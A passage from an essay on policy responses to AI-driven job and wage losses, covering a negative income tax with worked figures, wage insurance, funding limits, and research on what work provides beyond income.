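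The paper's assessments came from an automated method that uses several agents. If those agents run on similar models, they may share blind spots, so their agreement would be less reassuring than agreement among economists who reached their views independently.

A negative income tax pays money to people whose earnings fall below a certain level. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, the formula is:

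payment = $15,000 − 0.5 × earnings, until the payment reaches zero at $30,000

Under the policy, a person with no earnings gets $15,000. If someone's pay falls from $28,000 to $18,000, their payment rises from $1,000 to $6,000, so their total income falls by $5,000 instead of $10,000. The policy works the same way whether AI lowers someone's pay or eliminates their job, and the government never has to decide whether AI was the cause. This is a considerable advantage, because that is hard to establish for a whole economy and even harder for one worker.

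It would do nothing, however, for a lawyer whose pay fell from $100,000 to $70,000, because both salaries are far above the limit. The wage model predicts this kind of loss for specialists when minimal AGI arrives. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that governments design and test wage insurance, which replaces part of the difference between an old salary and a lower new one. If it covered half, the lawyer would get $15,000 a year while it lasted. Wage insurance suits a temporary setback better than a permanent fall in what a skill is worth, since no government would want to pay people forever according to what they earned in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment also recommends practical training programmes and better data collection, and the problems with the employment figures are a strong reason to collect better data.

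If wages fall across the economy, a negative income tax costs more because more people qualify, while revenue from taxes on wages shrinks. Governments would need to collect more from profits, property or computing, and countries without large AI companies might have little of that to tax. A company that sells AI also has an obvious interest in policies that compensate people after it deploys its products rather than policies that slow deployment. That interest is a reason to want the same comparison from economists outside the industry, but not a reason to reject the negative income tax, which is a respectable idea that long predates AI.

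### What work provides besides income

Money would not replace everything that people get from a job. The institute has published a separate essay, *What is work for?*, on this subject. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) surveys findings by psychologists, sociologists and economists on people who don't work, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income. The studies come from OECD countries, China, India and the Gulf states.

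Comparing these groups helps because they lack a job for different reasons. An unemployed person has usually lost income, routine and status all at once, without choosing to. A lottery winner who resigns has lost the job but has plenty of money and made the decision freely. If work itself were what made people happy, both should suffer. Gabriel identifies three things that affect how people fare without paid work:

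- whether they chose to leave, and how much control they have over their lives afterwards
- whether they can get the other benefits of a job elsewhere, for example from volunteering, hobbies or employment provided by the state
- the society around them, including its attitudes to work and the strength of its safety net

None of these groups closely matches people who lose their jobs to AI. Lottery winners are rare, and nearly everyone they know still goes to work. If AI replaced a whole profession, its members would know others in the same position, and unemployment might carry less shame. But a town where most people had been forced out of work would have little in common with a retirement community, even if the government paid everyone the same pension.

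Governments would also have to decide how far to protect work for its own sake. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) sets out the choice. If a job matters only for its income, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) can replace it. If work is a source of meaning that nothing else can supply, a government might instead guarantee everyone a job. But many liberals think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life, and a job guarantee favours people who find meaning in employment over those who would rather paint or look after their grandchildren.

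Gabriel's emphasis on choice suggests a partial solution, which is to offer the income unconditionally and the job to anyone who wants it. This would cost more than either policy alone for people who took both. It might also fail if people could tell that their jobs were unnecessary, because someone whose sense of purpose came from being needed may get little from a job that exists only to keep them busy.

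Cowen worries about the opposite problem, that people after AGI will be asking "how do I deal with all the meaning my life will have?", and he expects a kind of exhaustion. That may be a fair prediction for a successful economist with more projects than time, but it is less convincing for someone who had no say in leaving their job and has little money to start anything new.

If minimal AGI lowers pay but leaves people employed, as in the wage model, they would lose income but keep their colleagues and routine. A government can replace the lost income with a payment. If they also lost their jobs, the same payment would make up for much less of their loss, because it wouldn't replace the colleagues and routine.
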